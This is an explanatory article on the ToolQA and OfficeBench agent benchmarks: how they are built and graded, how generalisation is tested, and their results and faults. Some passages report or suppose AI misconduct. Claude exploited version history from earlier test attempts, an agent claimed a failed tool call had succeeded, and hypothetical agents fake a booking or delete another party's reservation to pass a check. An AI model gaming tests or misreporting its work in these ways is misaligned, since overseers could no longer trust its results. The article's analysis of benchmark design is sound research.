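# ToolQA and OfficeBench: testing how language-model agents retrieve information, use tools and generalise

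## How a benchmark for tool-using agents works

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in and produces text. By itself it cannot open a spreadsheet or look up a flight. A language-model agent is a model inside a program that lets it call outside functions, known as tools, and read what they return. The agent repeats these steps until it submits an answer or finishes a job. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic way of marking each attempt. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents and to find out whether an agent trained on some tasks can handle others.

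ToolQA and OfficeBench are two early benchmarks for tool-using agents. *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains questions whose answers lie in databases, graphs and text collections outside the model. *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains tasks that run across office applications such as email, calendar and spreadsheets. They differ in where their tasks come from and what counts as success, and both differences limit what anyone can conclude from a score.

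### The agent loop

Many agents follow a pattern described in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting". The model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading an observation.

Suppose a school keeps one table of clubs and another of rooms, and someone asks how many seats there are in the room where the chess club meets. The agent has three tools. `find_club` takes a club's name and returns its day and room, `find_room` takes a room and returns its floor and number of seats, and `finish` submits an answer. The model first writes a thought saying that it needs the room before it can look up the seats. It then writes an action, `find_club("chess")`. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result, "Thursday, B12", to the model's input as an observation. On the next round, the model writes `find_room("B12")` and gets back "first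 floor, 24 seats". It then writes `finish("24")` and the run ends.

The model could not have written the second call at the start because it did not yet have the room. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, use this dependence to distinguish single-step tool use, where a model writes all its calls at once, from multi-step tool use, where each batch of calls depends on the results of the previous batch.

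In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the agent at step *t* chooses an action *a*ₜ based on its context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the record of its observations and actions so far. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from *A*, the tool calls, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of all language. A thought, such as "the chess club should move to a bigger room", is an action in *L*. It only adds to the context on which later actions depend, without changing anything outside the model or returning an observation.

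The original tools were simple. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model could search for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish. It learned the format from worked examples in its prompt, six for one set of questions and three for another. Developers have since trained models on tool use directly, but the loop is the same.

### The parts of a benchmark

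*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests, breaks a task into a user's request, the initial state of the environment, the available tools and an expected outcome. The environment is whatever the tools can read or change, which here means two tables and elsewhere can mean mailboxes, files or a whole website. It has to start in the same state for every attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, describes internal tests in which the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that builders freeze the environment on the day they release the benchmark.

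The tool pool is the full set of tools available to the agent during a task, including any the task doesn't need. The school agent had three tools and used them all. With thirty, it would also have had to choose which ones to use.

The harness is the software and prompt around the model. It fixes how the tools are described, how the model must write an action and how many steps it may take. Anthropic calls this the agent harness, to distinguish it from the evaluation harness, which sets up tasks, records runs and marks them. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction. A benchmark score measures the model and the agent harness together. For example, if the harness allows only two steps, the school agent fails the chess question however good its model is.

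A checker is the code that accepts or rejects the result. The score on most benchmarks is then the success rate:

success rate = tasks the checker accepts ÷ all tasks attempted

An agent's success rate is the fraction of tasks on which it satisfies the checker, so an agent that passes 30 of 100 tasks has a success rate of 30%. Wang and colleagues call this fraction the pass rate. It is an estimate, because an agent can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next.

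A benchmark's scores are reliable only if its checker is right. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* writes this assumption as an equation, *E*(τ) = *H*(τ), where τ is the record of a run, *E* is the benchmark's verdict and *H* is the verdict of an expert who reads the whole record. The equation fails when a checker accepts bad work or rejects good work. Which error is the greater risk depends largely on what the checker examines.

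### Checking answers, states and calls

The chess question can be graded by comparing the submitted answer with 24, and ToolQA grades answers this way. Zhuang and colleagues' code puts the agent's answer and the correct one into the same format and checks for an exact match, ignoring which tools the agent used. This method is objective and takes little effort, but an agent that guessed 24 would pass. Exact matching can also fail an agent that answered correctly. Anthropic reports that the grading on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, penalised the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

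Many tasks have no answer to compare with a correct one. An agent asked to book B12 for next Thursday may report success without booking anything, so the checker has to look in the bookings table. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls this final-state evaluation. The agent succeeds if the environment ends in a state equivalent to a target state, which the builders define with a reference sequence of calls. The agent doesn't have to follow that sequence. OfficeBench uses this kind of evaluation, since its checkers inspect the files that the agent leaves behind.

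Benchmark designers must choose how much of the state to compare. A checker that requires an identical copy rejects harmless differences, such as a booking titled "Chess" instead of "Chess club". The checkers in *CompoWorld* (2026), a system for generating training tasks, test only the conditions relevant to the task and let unrelated fields vary, but this can leave damage elsewhere undetected. For example, an agent that books B12 by deleting the choir's reservation would pass a check that looked only for the new row.

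The remaining option is to check the tool calls themselves. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark from 2025, parses each call into a syntax tree, a structured form that lets code check the function and its arguments. According to *GroundEval* (2026), another benchmark, TRAJECT-Bench, scores the choice of tools, the correctness of arguments and the order of dependent calls, because its designers believe a final answer hides all three. *AgriGym* (2026), a benchmark of farming consultations, gives this view some support. It scores the answer and the process separately, and some of its runs reached an adequate answer through an inadequate process. Less often, an adequate process led to an inadequate answer.

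Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. In practice, whether a benchmark should check the steps depends on whether they matter in themselves. A support agent that pays a refund without verifying the customer's identity has done something wrong even if the refund was due, whereas a school agent that lists every room to find room B12 has only been slow. Neither ToolQA nor OfficeBench requires a particular sequence.

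### Templates, instances and unique tasks

A template is a question or task pattern with blanks. One ToolQA template is "Did the flight from {Origin} to {Dest} on {Date} get canceled or diverted?" Filling the blanks with LAX, MDW and 01/09/22 produces an instance, one concrete question. A unique task is one that somebody wrote individually, without a template. An example from OfficeBench is adding Bob's exam score of 98 to a particular spreadsheet.

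Templates save labour because one template yields as many questions as there are values to put in it, and one program can compute all the answers. But questions from the same template are not independent tests. An agent that has worked out the procedure for one flight has more or less worked it out for all of them, so the number of templates is a better guide to a benchmark's breadth than the number of questions. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on websites, has 812 tasks but 241 templates, or about 3.3 tasks per template.

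Neither label is enough to determine how similar two tasks are to carry out. One WebArena template is to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, and the steps depend on which sites are filled in. Two people working independently may also each write a task that amounts to reading a spreadsheet and sending an email. Keren and colleagues therefore measure a benchmark's coverage by the ordered list of tools in each reference solution, which makes the two spreadsheet tasks near-duplicates even if they are worded differently.

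### Four senses of generalisation

An agent generalises when it succeeds on tasks unlike those it has practised, and tasks can differ in several ways. Suppose the school agent has trained on questions of the form "How many seats does the room where {club} meets have?" and, separately, on "Who has booked {room} on {day}?" It answers the second kind with another tool, `list_bookings`.

| What is new | Test question | What the agent must now do |
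|---|---|---|
| Values in a known template | How many seats does the room where the choir meets have? | Repeat the same calls with another name |
| A template, with known tools | On which floor does the choir meet? | Make the same calls but read a different field |
| A combination of known tools | Is the room where the choir meets free on Friday? | Pass the result of `find_club` to `list_bookings`, which it has never done |
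| A tool | Does the room where the choir meets have a projector? | Learn from its documentation how to use `find_equipment` |

Published tests group these cases differently. *ToolLLM* (2023) has three levels: new instructions for tools in the training data, new tools from a familiar category, and new tools from an unfamiliar category. The first level covers the top three rows of the table without distinguishing them. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) combines seen and unseen questions with seen and unseen tools, giving four cases. In one of them, a familiar question returns after a more suitable tool has appeared, and the agent has to switch to the new tool. The questions behind the *GenTool* data need only one tool each, so new combinations of tools never arise.

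Xu and colleagues put a number on new combinations. For each test task *t* they find the closest worked example *e*, and then average the distances over the test set:

*S* = average over *t* of minₑ *d*(*t*, *e*)

The distance *d* is large when randomly dropping and inserting functions would be unlikely to turn the example's set of functions into the set the test task needs. WebShop, a simulated shopping site with two functions that both appear in the examples, scores 0. VirtualHome, a simulation of household chores with 40 functions, scores 12.3. A task can be hard without being new in this sense. In WebShop, for example, the agent has to work out from the page which button to press.

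*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which tools can be new to an agent. A tool may change only its name, it may keep its name but behave differently, or several tools may merge, split or swap their order. In one test, the agent must call tool B before tool A after always doing the opposite in training. An agent that can handle a renamed tool might still fail this test.

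Which of these a test measures depends on how its designers separate training tasks from test tasks. If they split the instances at random, most templates appear in both sets. In *MAG* (2026), a study that trained web agents on WebArena, only 15 of the 174 test tasks come from templates that are absent from the training set, and the paper describes the training gains as largely generalisation within templates. Holding out whole templates is stricter, but a held-out template may still require a familiar sequence of tools, as the question about the choir's floor does. Designers must hold out sequences to test new combinations of tools, and must keep a tool out of training altogether to test how agents handle new tools.

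An agent can pass a test of one of the four senses and still fail a test of a supposedly easier one. New values can require a new sequence of calls, as the WebArena account template shows. Failures are also hard to interpret. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) builds tasks from three to eight familiar web components, but tasks with more components are usually longer, so a failure at eight may be due as much to length as to the combination.

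Worked examples in a prompt also count as practice for the test. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in household text games to how closely the prompt's examples resembled the test tasks, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. If that is right, an agent never trained on a benchmark may still be showing only the narrowest kind of generalisation.

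### What the two benchmarks were for

Zhuang and colleagues designed ToolQA to stop models answering from memory. If the facts behind a question were in a model's training text, the model could answer correctly without using tools, and earlier tests could not distinguish recall from tool use. The team therefore looked for data that models had not memorised, and kept question templates that required a model to consult that data.

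Wang and colleagues were concerned that existing benchmarks for office work stopped at extracting facts from invoices, forms and receipts. In an actual office, someone then has to enter the figures in the accounting software, flag discrepancies and write payment reminders. OfficeBench's tasks therefore span applications, and the agent has to decide when it has what it needs from one and should move to the next.

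Neither benchmark aims specifically to test generalisation, so a researcher who trains an agent on ToolQA or OfficeBench must choose which tasks to hold out from training. That choice determines which of the four senses of generalisation the success rate measures.

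## ToolQA: questions generated from templates over external data

Zhuang and colleagues built ToolQA in three phases. They gathered data that language models were unlikely to have memorised, had ChatGPT propose question templates for people to select from, and wrote programs to compute the correct answers. The benchmark has 800 easy questions and 730 hard ones.

### Choosing unfamiliar data

ToolQA uses eight data sources, chosen to meet three conditions. The data should not overlap with models' training text, should contain facts that a model could not supply by reasoning alone, and should hold everything an agent needs to answer the questions.

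| Source | Contents | Entries | Easy questions (templates) | Hard questions (templates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Flight records, 2022–2023 | 4,078,318 | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| Coffee | Daily coffee prices, 2000–2022 | 5,746 | 100 (8) | 130 (13) |
| Yelp | Businesses in the US and Canada | 150,346 | 100 (11) | 100 (10) |
| Airbnb | Places to stay in New York | 102,599 | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
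| DBLP | Graphs of computer scientists and their papers | 553,320 | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| SciREX | Machine-learning papers | 438 | 100 (1) | 100 (4) |
| Agenda | Invented diary entries | 10,000 | 100 (5) | 100 (5) |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | none | 100 (none) | none |
| Total | | | 800 (55) | 730 (62) |

Models were expected not to know the data, for reasons that differed by source. The flight records and the latest coffee prices were too recent for the models of early 2023. The Yelp and Airbnb data were older but so detailed that few models would remember, for example, the minimum stay at a particular flat in Brooklyn. SciREX papers report exact test scores, which models tend to make up. The DBLP graphs use records from after 2020 to link authors to their co-authors and papers to the papers they cite.

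Agenda stands in for private data. To avoid using real people's diaries, the team had ChatGPT invent names and events, combined them at random with dates, and had ChatGPT write each entry as a short passage.

Unlike the other seven sources, GSM8K requires no lookup, because each problem contains all the facts needed to solve it. It is an existing collection of word problems, from which ToolQA takes 100 that ChatGPT had got wrong. A calculator or a code interpreter might help with these.

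### From templates to questions and answers

For each source, Zhuang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for about 50 varied and challenging question templates. They then removed by hand the templates that ChatGPT could answer from memory more than half the time, such as the distance between two airports. They also removed templates about information missing from the data, such as ticket prices, which the flight records do not include. They kept 117 templates in total.

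The first rule made questions answerable from memory less common but did not rule them out, because a template would have passed even if ChatGPT could answer 40% of its questions without any tools.

A program then filled the blanks with values from the data. Easy questions mostly ask for a single fact, while hard questions require an operation such as an average or a comparison over several records. Two coffee templates show the difference:

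- Easy: "What was the highest coffee price on {DATE}?"
- Hard: "What was the highest coffee price from {START-DATE} to {END-DATE}?"

An agent can answer the easy question by filtering the table down to one row and reading one column. For the hard question, filtering may leave hundreds of rows, and the agent has to find the largest value among them.

The team also wrote a program for each template to work out the answer. The program takes the values that fill the blanks in the question and runs a fixed chain of operations, such as loading a table, filtering it and reading an entry. An agent under test doesn't have to follow that chain.

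### The tools and a worked question

An agent working on ToolQA has 13 tools.

| Type | Tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Agenda retriever, SciREX retriever | Find passages related to a search phrase |
| Database | Load, filter, get value | Open a table, keep the matching rows, read a column |
| Mathematics | Calculator | Evaluate a formula |
| Graph | Load, check neighbours, check node, check edge | Open a graph and inspect its entries and links |
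| Code | SQL interpreter, Python interpreter | Run a database query or a program |
| System | Finish | Submit the answer |

All 13 tools are available for every question, though a typical question needs only a few. In one worked example from the original prompt, the question is how many extra minutes flight DL1575 took from Atlanta (ATL) to Orlando (MCO) on 12 January 2022, and the solution uses six tool calls.

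| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `LoadDB[flights]` | The names of the table's columns |
| `FilterDB[...]` with flight number 1575, the date, ATL and MCO | One row |
| `GetValue[DepDelay]` | −7 |
| `GetValue[ArrDelay]` | −17 |
| `Calculate[(-17)-(-7)]` | −10 |
| `Finish[-10]` | Run ends |

The flight left 7 minutes early and arrived 17 minutes early, so it took 10 minutes less than scheduled. To calculate this, the agent has to know, without being told in the question, that "DL1575" combines an airline code with a flight number, that a negative delay means the flight was early, and that "extra minutes" means arrival delay minus departure delay. The filter in the example also omits the airline code, and works only because the route and date happen to narrow the results to a single row.

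### Results in 2023

Zhuang and colleagues tested models with and without tools. The table shows success rates in per cent for ChatGPT alone and for the best ReAct agent at each difficulty level, which was based on GPT-3 for easy questions and GPT-3.5 for hard ones.

| Source | ChatGPT alone, easy | ReAct (GPT-3), easy | ChatGPT alone, hard | ReAct (GPT-3.5), hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 2.0 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
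| Coffee | 0.0 | 90.0 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
| Yelp | 15.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Airbnb | 0.0 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| DBLP | 0.0 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| SciREX | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Agenda | 0.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| GSM8K | 26.0 | 32.0 | – | – |
| Average | 5.6 | 43.1 | 2.0 | 8.2 |

Access to tools was not enough for good results. Chameleon, a method in which the model plans all its tool calls before making any, answered only 10.6% of easy questions and 1.9% of hard ones correctly. Unlike a ReAct agent, it could not try something else when a call failed. The team had no access to GPT-4, so these figures describe models that were already behind the best of their time.

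GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 on easy questions (43.1% against 36.8%) but worse on hard ones (5.1% against 8.2%). The team suggests that GPT-3 was better at copying the format of the worked examples, while GPT-3.5 was better at finding solutions that the examples did not contain. On a question about the average coffee price between October 2019 and July 2021, the GPT-3 agent filtered the table to 435 rows, printed every price and exceeded its context limit. The GPT-3.5 agent tried and failed to compute the average with the calculator, then wrote an SQL query that returned the right figure.

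The prompt may explain part of the gap in scores between easy and hard questions. It contained eight worked examples, which the team describes as demonstrations of tools, not tasks, but six of them have the same question as an easy template, three word for word apart from the values. None involves a calculation over many rows of a table, which many of the hard questions require. The agents had therefore seen solutions to several kinds of easy question but had to work out most of the hard ones themselves, so the easy score partly measures how well an agent handles new values in a known template.

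### How the agents failed

Zhuang and colleagues sorted the errors of the GPT-3.5 agent into seven types.

| Type of error | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arguments in a tool call | 44.56 | 48.23 |
| Wrong data source | 18.04 | 7.48 |
| Context too long | 10.88 | 16.63 |
| Impossible action, such as calling a tool that does not exist | 9.02 | 9.15 |
| Misunderstood observation | 6.90 | 0.83 |
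| Search returned unhelpful text | 5.84 | 10.19 |
| Invented observation | 4.77 | 7.48 |

Almost half of the errors were wrong arguments in tool calls. In one run, the agent put quotation marks around a date and the filter rejected it. On easy questions, the agent made 120 argument errors with the three database tools. On hard questions that number fell to 95, but errors with the SQL and Python tools were nearly ten times as common, because the agent turned to code when it had no pattern to follow in the examples.

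Choosing the wrong source was the next most common problem on easy questions. The agent often searched the diary entries when the answer was in the flight, coffee, Yelp or Airbnb table, possibly because those questions also mention dates. It also confused the two academic sources, SciREX and DBLP.

Invented observations were rarer but harder to notice. In one case, the agent was asked how much the coffee price had changed between two dates. It wrote a filter that returned an error, but stated in its next thought that the filter had succeeded and left one row. It then submitted 23.75, when the correct answer was 10.5.

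The table gives only a rough picture. The agent failed 506 easy questions and 667 hard ones, but the team reports 377 and 436 errors without explaining the difference. The percentages for hard questions also match whole numbers of errors only if the total was 481, not 436.

### Exact-match scoring

Zhuang and colleagues list five rules for standardising answers before the exact-match check. The checker converts times to one format, so "18:06" and "1806.0" both become "1806". It also removes currency units, punctuation, articles and extra spaces. They argue that these rules prevent most unfair rejections, because nearly all the answers are numbers or names.

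Rounding can still cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The SQL query for the average coffee price returned 120.94999999999989, and the stored answer was 120.9. The agent happened to cut its answer to one decimal place and passed. It would have failed if it had submitted the full figure or rounded it to 120.95, although the question doesn't say how many decimals to give.

The punctuation rule can also let wrong answers pass. Taken literally, it deletes decimal points and minus signs, so an agent that answered 10 to the question about flight DL1575 would pass despite the wrong sign, and 12.09 would count as equal to 120.9. A correct star rating could also fail, because the rule turns "4.0" into "40" but leaves "4" unchanged.

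A question about who wrote a paper has one correct set of names but many ways to write it. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on ToolQA in *Memento No More* and specified the answer format in the questions. They told the agent to separate authors with a comma and a space. For diary questions, they told it to copy the location exactly as the entry gives it, so "the garden of The Central Park" is right and "Central Park" is wrong.

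### Questions with wrong or unreachable answers

Before training their agent, Alakuijala and colleagues checked whether the questions could be answered, and they left out two of the eight sources. They dropped GSM8K because their agent could already run Python and needed no other tools for arithmetic. They dropped SciREX because its search tool often failed to return the relevant passages, even when people wrote the search phrases. These failures probably explain much of why the best agent scored only 3% on easy SciREX questions in 2023.

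The remaining six sources have 1,230 questions from 112 templates. The team found faults in every one of them.

| Source | Original questions (templates) | Kept (templates) | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 200 (20) | 168 (15) | Index files that conflicted with each other and with the graph |
| Agenda | 200 (10) | 140 (7) | Search tool failed to return the relevant entries |
| Yelp | 200 (21) | 180 (20) | Missing addresses, several matching rows, wrong distances |
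| Airbnb | 200 (20) | 168 (17) | Several matching rows, wrong answers |
| Flight | 200 (20) | 200 (20) | 500 miles in the question, 300 in the calculation |
| Coffee | 230 (21) | 230 (21) | Wrong price ranges, no data for the previous day |

The team repaired the questions it could and removed the rest. The paper says 1,076 questions were kept, but the figures for the six groups add up to 1,086. The template counts do add up to the stated 100. Some of the 168 DBLP questions are replacements the team generated for discarded ones, so fewer than 168 of the originals survived.

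Several of these faults follow from the way ToolQA computes its answers. When one program answers every question from a template, a mistake in that program affects all of them. For example, the program for the template about flights of more than 500 miles counted flights of more than 300 miles, so an agent that followed the question correctly would normally get a different number and fail.

The benchmark may contain another mistake of this kind. In an example printed in the original paper, the question asks what percentage of flights from an airport were delayed on a given day, but the answer program counts cancelled flights. Alakuijala and colleagues kept all 200 flight questions and mention correcting only the distance. Either the released program differs from the printed one, or the error is still in the benchmark.

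When cleaning the DBLP questions, the team excluded those whose correct answers no agent could reliably find. Most of these were presumably broken, but this would also have removed any sound question that was too hard for every agent. The cleaned set allows individual answers to be marked more reliably, but its scores probably somewhat overstate how well agents do on the original task.

The original paper's lists of templates also disagree with its counts. It reports 13 hard coffee templates but lists only 11. The count is probably right, because 13 templates would give exactly ten questions each for the 130 hard coffee questions, and Alakuijala and colleagues found 21 coffee templates in the data, which matches 8 easy plus 13 hard. For SciREX, the paper reports four hard templates but lists five, one of which is also the only easy template. Without that duplicate, the list matches the count.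 The counts are the same in the version Zhuang and colleagues posted in June 2023 and the one they published at the NeurIPS conference.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do much better on ToolQA, but their scores depend heavily on the set-up. The highest scores come from the cleaned questions. Alakuijala and colleagues measured 92.8% for GPT-4o and 87.5% for DeepSeek-V3 on easy and hard questions together, using long prompts of advice tuned on training questions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, scored 61.0% with only the tool documentation and 88.4% with the advice added.

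Scores were far lower without this preparation. In *Reason-Plan-ReAct*, Molinari and Ciravegna (2025) tested four open models from the gpt-oss and Qwen3 families on five of the sources. They reported the models' average success rate with a standard ReAct agent and with their own design, in which one agent plans the work and another calls the tools.

| Source | ReAct, easy (%) | Planner and executor, easy (%) | ReAct, hard (%) | Planner and executor, hard (%) |
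|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 63 | 52 | 40 | 25 |
| SciREX | 9 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Flight | 47 | 34 | 13 | 10 |
| Airbnb | 61 | 69 | 22 | 26 |
| Coffee | 55 | 66 | 8 | 27 |

The separate planner was meant to keep long tool outputs and failed calls from disrupting the main line of reasoning. It improved results a lot on hard coffee questions but worsened them on hard Yelp questions. Averaged over the five sources, the planner scored about 21% on hard questions and ReAct about 19%. Molinari and Ciravegna also gave the ReAct agent 100 steps on questions where it had run out of its original 20 and the planner had succeeded. Its performance rose by only 4.8% on average. SciREX scores stayed low throughout, which is consistent with the search tool being at fault.

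The most recent results, from November 2026, are in *CompSkill*. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the released ReAct agent with the original tools on 332 questions about the flight, coffee, Yelp and Airbnb tables. They compared runs using only the agent's normal prompt with runs that added a guide, a short document on how to query a particular table. Their method chooses the guide partly based on which guides had helped with similar questions before.

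| Model | No guide (%) | Chosen guide (%) | Complex questions, no guide (%) | Complex questions, chosen guide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 59.3 | 77.1 | 36.5 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.2 | 78.3 | 37.1 | 67.4 |

One question was what proportion of the Airbnb listings in a part of New York had a flexible cancellation policy. Both models failed when given a guide to looking up single listings and succeeded when given a guide to calculations over many listings. In general, a guide to the right table but the wrong kind of question did more harm than an unrelated document.

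GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 92.8% and GPT-5.6-luna scored 59.3%, but they were tested under different conditions, so the scores do not show that GPT-4o is better at this work. GPT-4o had corrected questions, tuned advice and a harness in which it wrote Python throughout, while GPT-5.6-luna had the 2023 harness and a setting that limited its reasoning. In both studies, written guidance raised scores by between 18 and 27 points with the model unchanged. This suggests that recent models fall short of a high score on ToolQA in large part because they lack knowledge of these particular tables and of the expected form of the answers. If the 332 questions include faulty ones like those that Alakuijala and colleagues removed, those questions account for some of the remaining failures.

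### Whether the questions require tools

Zhuang and colleagues state that every question in ToolQA can be answered only by using tools. Their results support this for most of the benchmark. Without tools, ChatGPT answered 45 of the 800 easy questions correctly, and 41 of those were about Yelp businesses or GSM8K problems. It answered only 4 of the 600 easy questions from the other six sources correctly.

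Some of the easy Yelp templates produce questions about which state a business is in, or whether it is still open. A model's training data may have covered a chain or a well-known restaurant, and a yes-or-no answer can be guessed, which could explain the 15% on Yelp. LLaMA-2 70B, an open model without tools, also scored 15%.

GSM8K is a clearer exception, because ChatGPT solved 26% of the problems even though the team had picked them because ChatGPT got them wrong. A model can fail a problem once and solve it on another attempt. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its score to 30%. The two ReAct agents, which had a calculator and a code interpreter, scored 32% and 23%. Tools made little difference to these problems, so the GSM8K score is not evidence of skill with tools.

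These results date from 2023, and the benchmark's protection against memorised answers has weakened since. Flights from 2022 were too recent for the training data of models at that time, but later training data covers that period. Most of the sources were already public datasets, the team has published its questions and answers online, and the invented diary entries are now public too. A model is still unlikely to have memorised one row among four million, but it might have memorised a published question together with its answer.

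Shen and colleagues provide some evidence on whether models rely on memorised answers. They generated 332 new questions by putting different values into the official templates. With guides chosen by their method, GPT-5.6-luna correctly answered 256 of the original questions and 256 of the new ones. With seven other ways of choosing guides, the change from the original questions to the new ones ranged from 3 more correct answers to 11 fewer. If the model had been relying on memorised answers, its score should have dropped much further. However, the new questions use the same tables and templates, so the comparison can't show whether the model had seen the data or learned the procedures in training.

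Running current models without tools, as Zhuang and colleagues did in 2023, would answer part of that question. None of the later ToolQA results described here includes such a test, since even the agents without guides had all the tools. Some newer benchmarks do include one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), six Qwen3 and Llama models without tools solved an average of 69.4% of the benchmark's easy tasks and 15.5% of its hard ones. Until someone repeats the test on ToolQA, it remains unclear how much of a recent model's score depends on the tools.

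## OfficeBench: individually written tasks across office applications

Annotators working for Wang and colleagues wrote OfficeBench's 300 tasks individually, and the team attached a checker to each. The tasks therefore vary more than ToolQA's templated questions, but the quality of the checking also varies more.

### A simulated office

OfficeBench runs in Docker, software that keeps programs in an isolated container with its own file system. Python libraries carry out the agent's operations and return the results as text instead of showing it a screen. For example, reading a spreadsheet returns a list of cells with their row and column numbers.

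OfficeBench represents the whole office as files. Each user has a folder of emails and a calendar file, and a data folder holds the documents, spreadsheets and images. When a run ends, the team saves the entire file system, so a checker can examine anything the agent has changed.

An agent works with nine applications, which have 23 operations between them.

| Application | Operations | What they do |
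|---|---|---|
| System | 2 | Switch to another application, submit the task |
| Word | 4 | Create, read and write documents, convert them to PDF |
| Excel | 5 | Create and read spreadsheets, set or delete a cell, convert to PDF |
| PDF | 3 | Read a PDF, convert it to an image or a Word document |
| Calendar | 3 | List, create and delete events |
| Email | 3 | List, read and send emails |
| OCR | 1 | Recognise the text in an image |
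| ChatGPT | 1 | Put a question to ChatGPT |
| Shell | 1 | Run a command |

Two of these applications make the scores harder to interpret. ChatGPT lets an agent give part of a task to another language model, so the model being tested may not have done all the work in a task it passes. An agent can probably use Shell in place of several other applications, because emails and calendars are plain text files that a command can read or change.

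Wang and colleagues invented the files' contents to avoid using private data. They used ChatGPT to write paragraphs and lists of names, and Python programs to generate random numbers. For a file of exam scores, they asked ChatGPT for common student names and gave each student a random score from 0 to 100. They made images and PDFs by laying out a web page and converting it.

### One application at a time

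An agent in OfficeBench has one application open at a time. Wang and colleagues describe this as a transition system, *E* = {*S*, *A*, *O*, *T*}, where *S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations. The state is the open application, and the transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* gives the next state for each state and action.

If the application open at step *t* has the operations α₁, …, αₘ, the agent may choose from

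{α₁, …, αₘ} ∪ {switch_app, submit}

With Calendar open, the agent has five actions to choose from instead of 23. Listing all the operations at once slightly lowered the overall pass rate of both models the team tested this way.

Only `switch_app` changes the formal state. Creating an event alters a calendar file, but the state is still "Calendar". The transition system therefore describes which actions are available but not the condition of the files, which the checkers examine.

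At each step, the model's prompt contains the task, a line about each application, the actions currently available and the full history of the run. Unlike the ToolQA prompt, it contains no worked examples, because the team did not want their choice of examples to influence the results. In one run from the paper, the agent is asked to add a meeting to Bob's calendar from 10:30 to 11:00, so it switches to Calendar, creates the event and submits.

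In the printed version of this prompt, the line on deleting an event names the action `create_event`, apparently by mistake. If the agents received the same text, an agent that followed it exactly could not have deleted an event with the Calendar application. The prompt that lists all the operations has the correct name.

A run normally ends when the agent submits, but it also ends after 50 steps or when the agent performs the same operation five times in a row. OfficeBench counts such repetition as a failure, so an agent that finished the work and then read the same file five times in a row to check it would fail even if the file was correct.

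### How annotators wrote the tasks

Wang and colleagues group the tasks by the number of applications they require. The examples below come from *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to shorten the record an agent keeps of its own run.

| Applications | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | 93 | Create a Word file and copy the contents of a text file into it |
| Two | 95 | Analyse a spreadsheet of grades and write a teaching report in Word |
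| Three | 112 | Read the company's revenues, email them to Bob and summarise them in a Word file |

For the two-application tasks, annotators had to think of realistic and varied jobs for every pair of applications. Leaving out System, which every task uses, there are 28 pairs, with an average of about 3.4 tasks each.

The annotators created the three-application tasks by adding an application to two-application tasks. One original task requires the agent to use Excel and Calendar to schedule a training session for everyone listed in a spreadsheet and put it in their calendars. The extended task also requires the agent to email the details to each participant.

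The number of applications in a task's label is approximate. In the paper's example for the pair PDF and Email, the agent has to take a notification from an image, which seems to need OCR as well. An agent that uses Shell well might need fewer applications than the number in the label.

### How independent the tasks are

Alakuijala and colleagues, who trained an agent on both OfficeBench and ToolQA, describe each OfficeBench task as unique and expect this to make generalisation harder. The tasks are unique in the sense that no two are instances of one template, but they are not independent of one another.

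An agent that completes the extended training-session task has done everything in the original. Since there are 112 three-application tasks and only 95 two-application tasks, some of the originals must have more than one extension. Because the 112 three-application tasks are extensions, at most 188 of the 300 tasks started as separate ideas.

These family relationships matter when researchers divide the tasks between training and testing. Alakuijala and colleagues assigned tasks at random and put 67% in the training set. If a three-application task was in the test set, its two-application original therefore had about a two-in-three chance of being in the training set. In that case, the test task shows whether the agent can add a step to a familiar job, which is less demanding than planning an unfamiliar one. To test how well the agent plans unfamiliar jobs, researchers would have to keep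 each original and its extensions together, either all in the training set or all in the test set.

Some tasks also appear to share files. Kang and colleagues made sure that no set of synthetic files occurred in both their training and test tasks, which would have been unnecessary if every task had its own files. Otherwise, an agent trained on one task might already have learned where to find the right column for a test task that uses the same spreadsheet. If the extended tasks use the same files as their originals, separating the files also keeps each original and its extensions together in either the training set or the test set.

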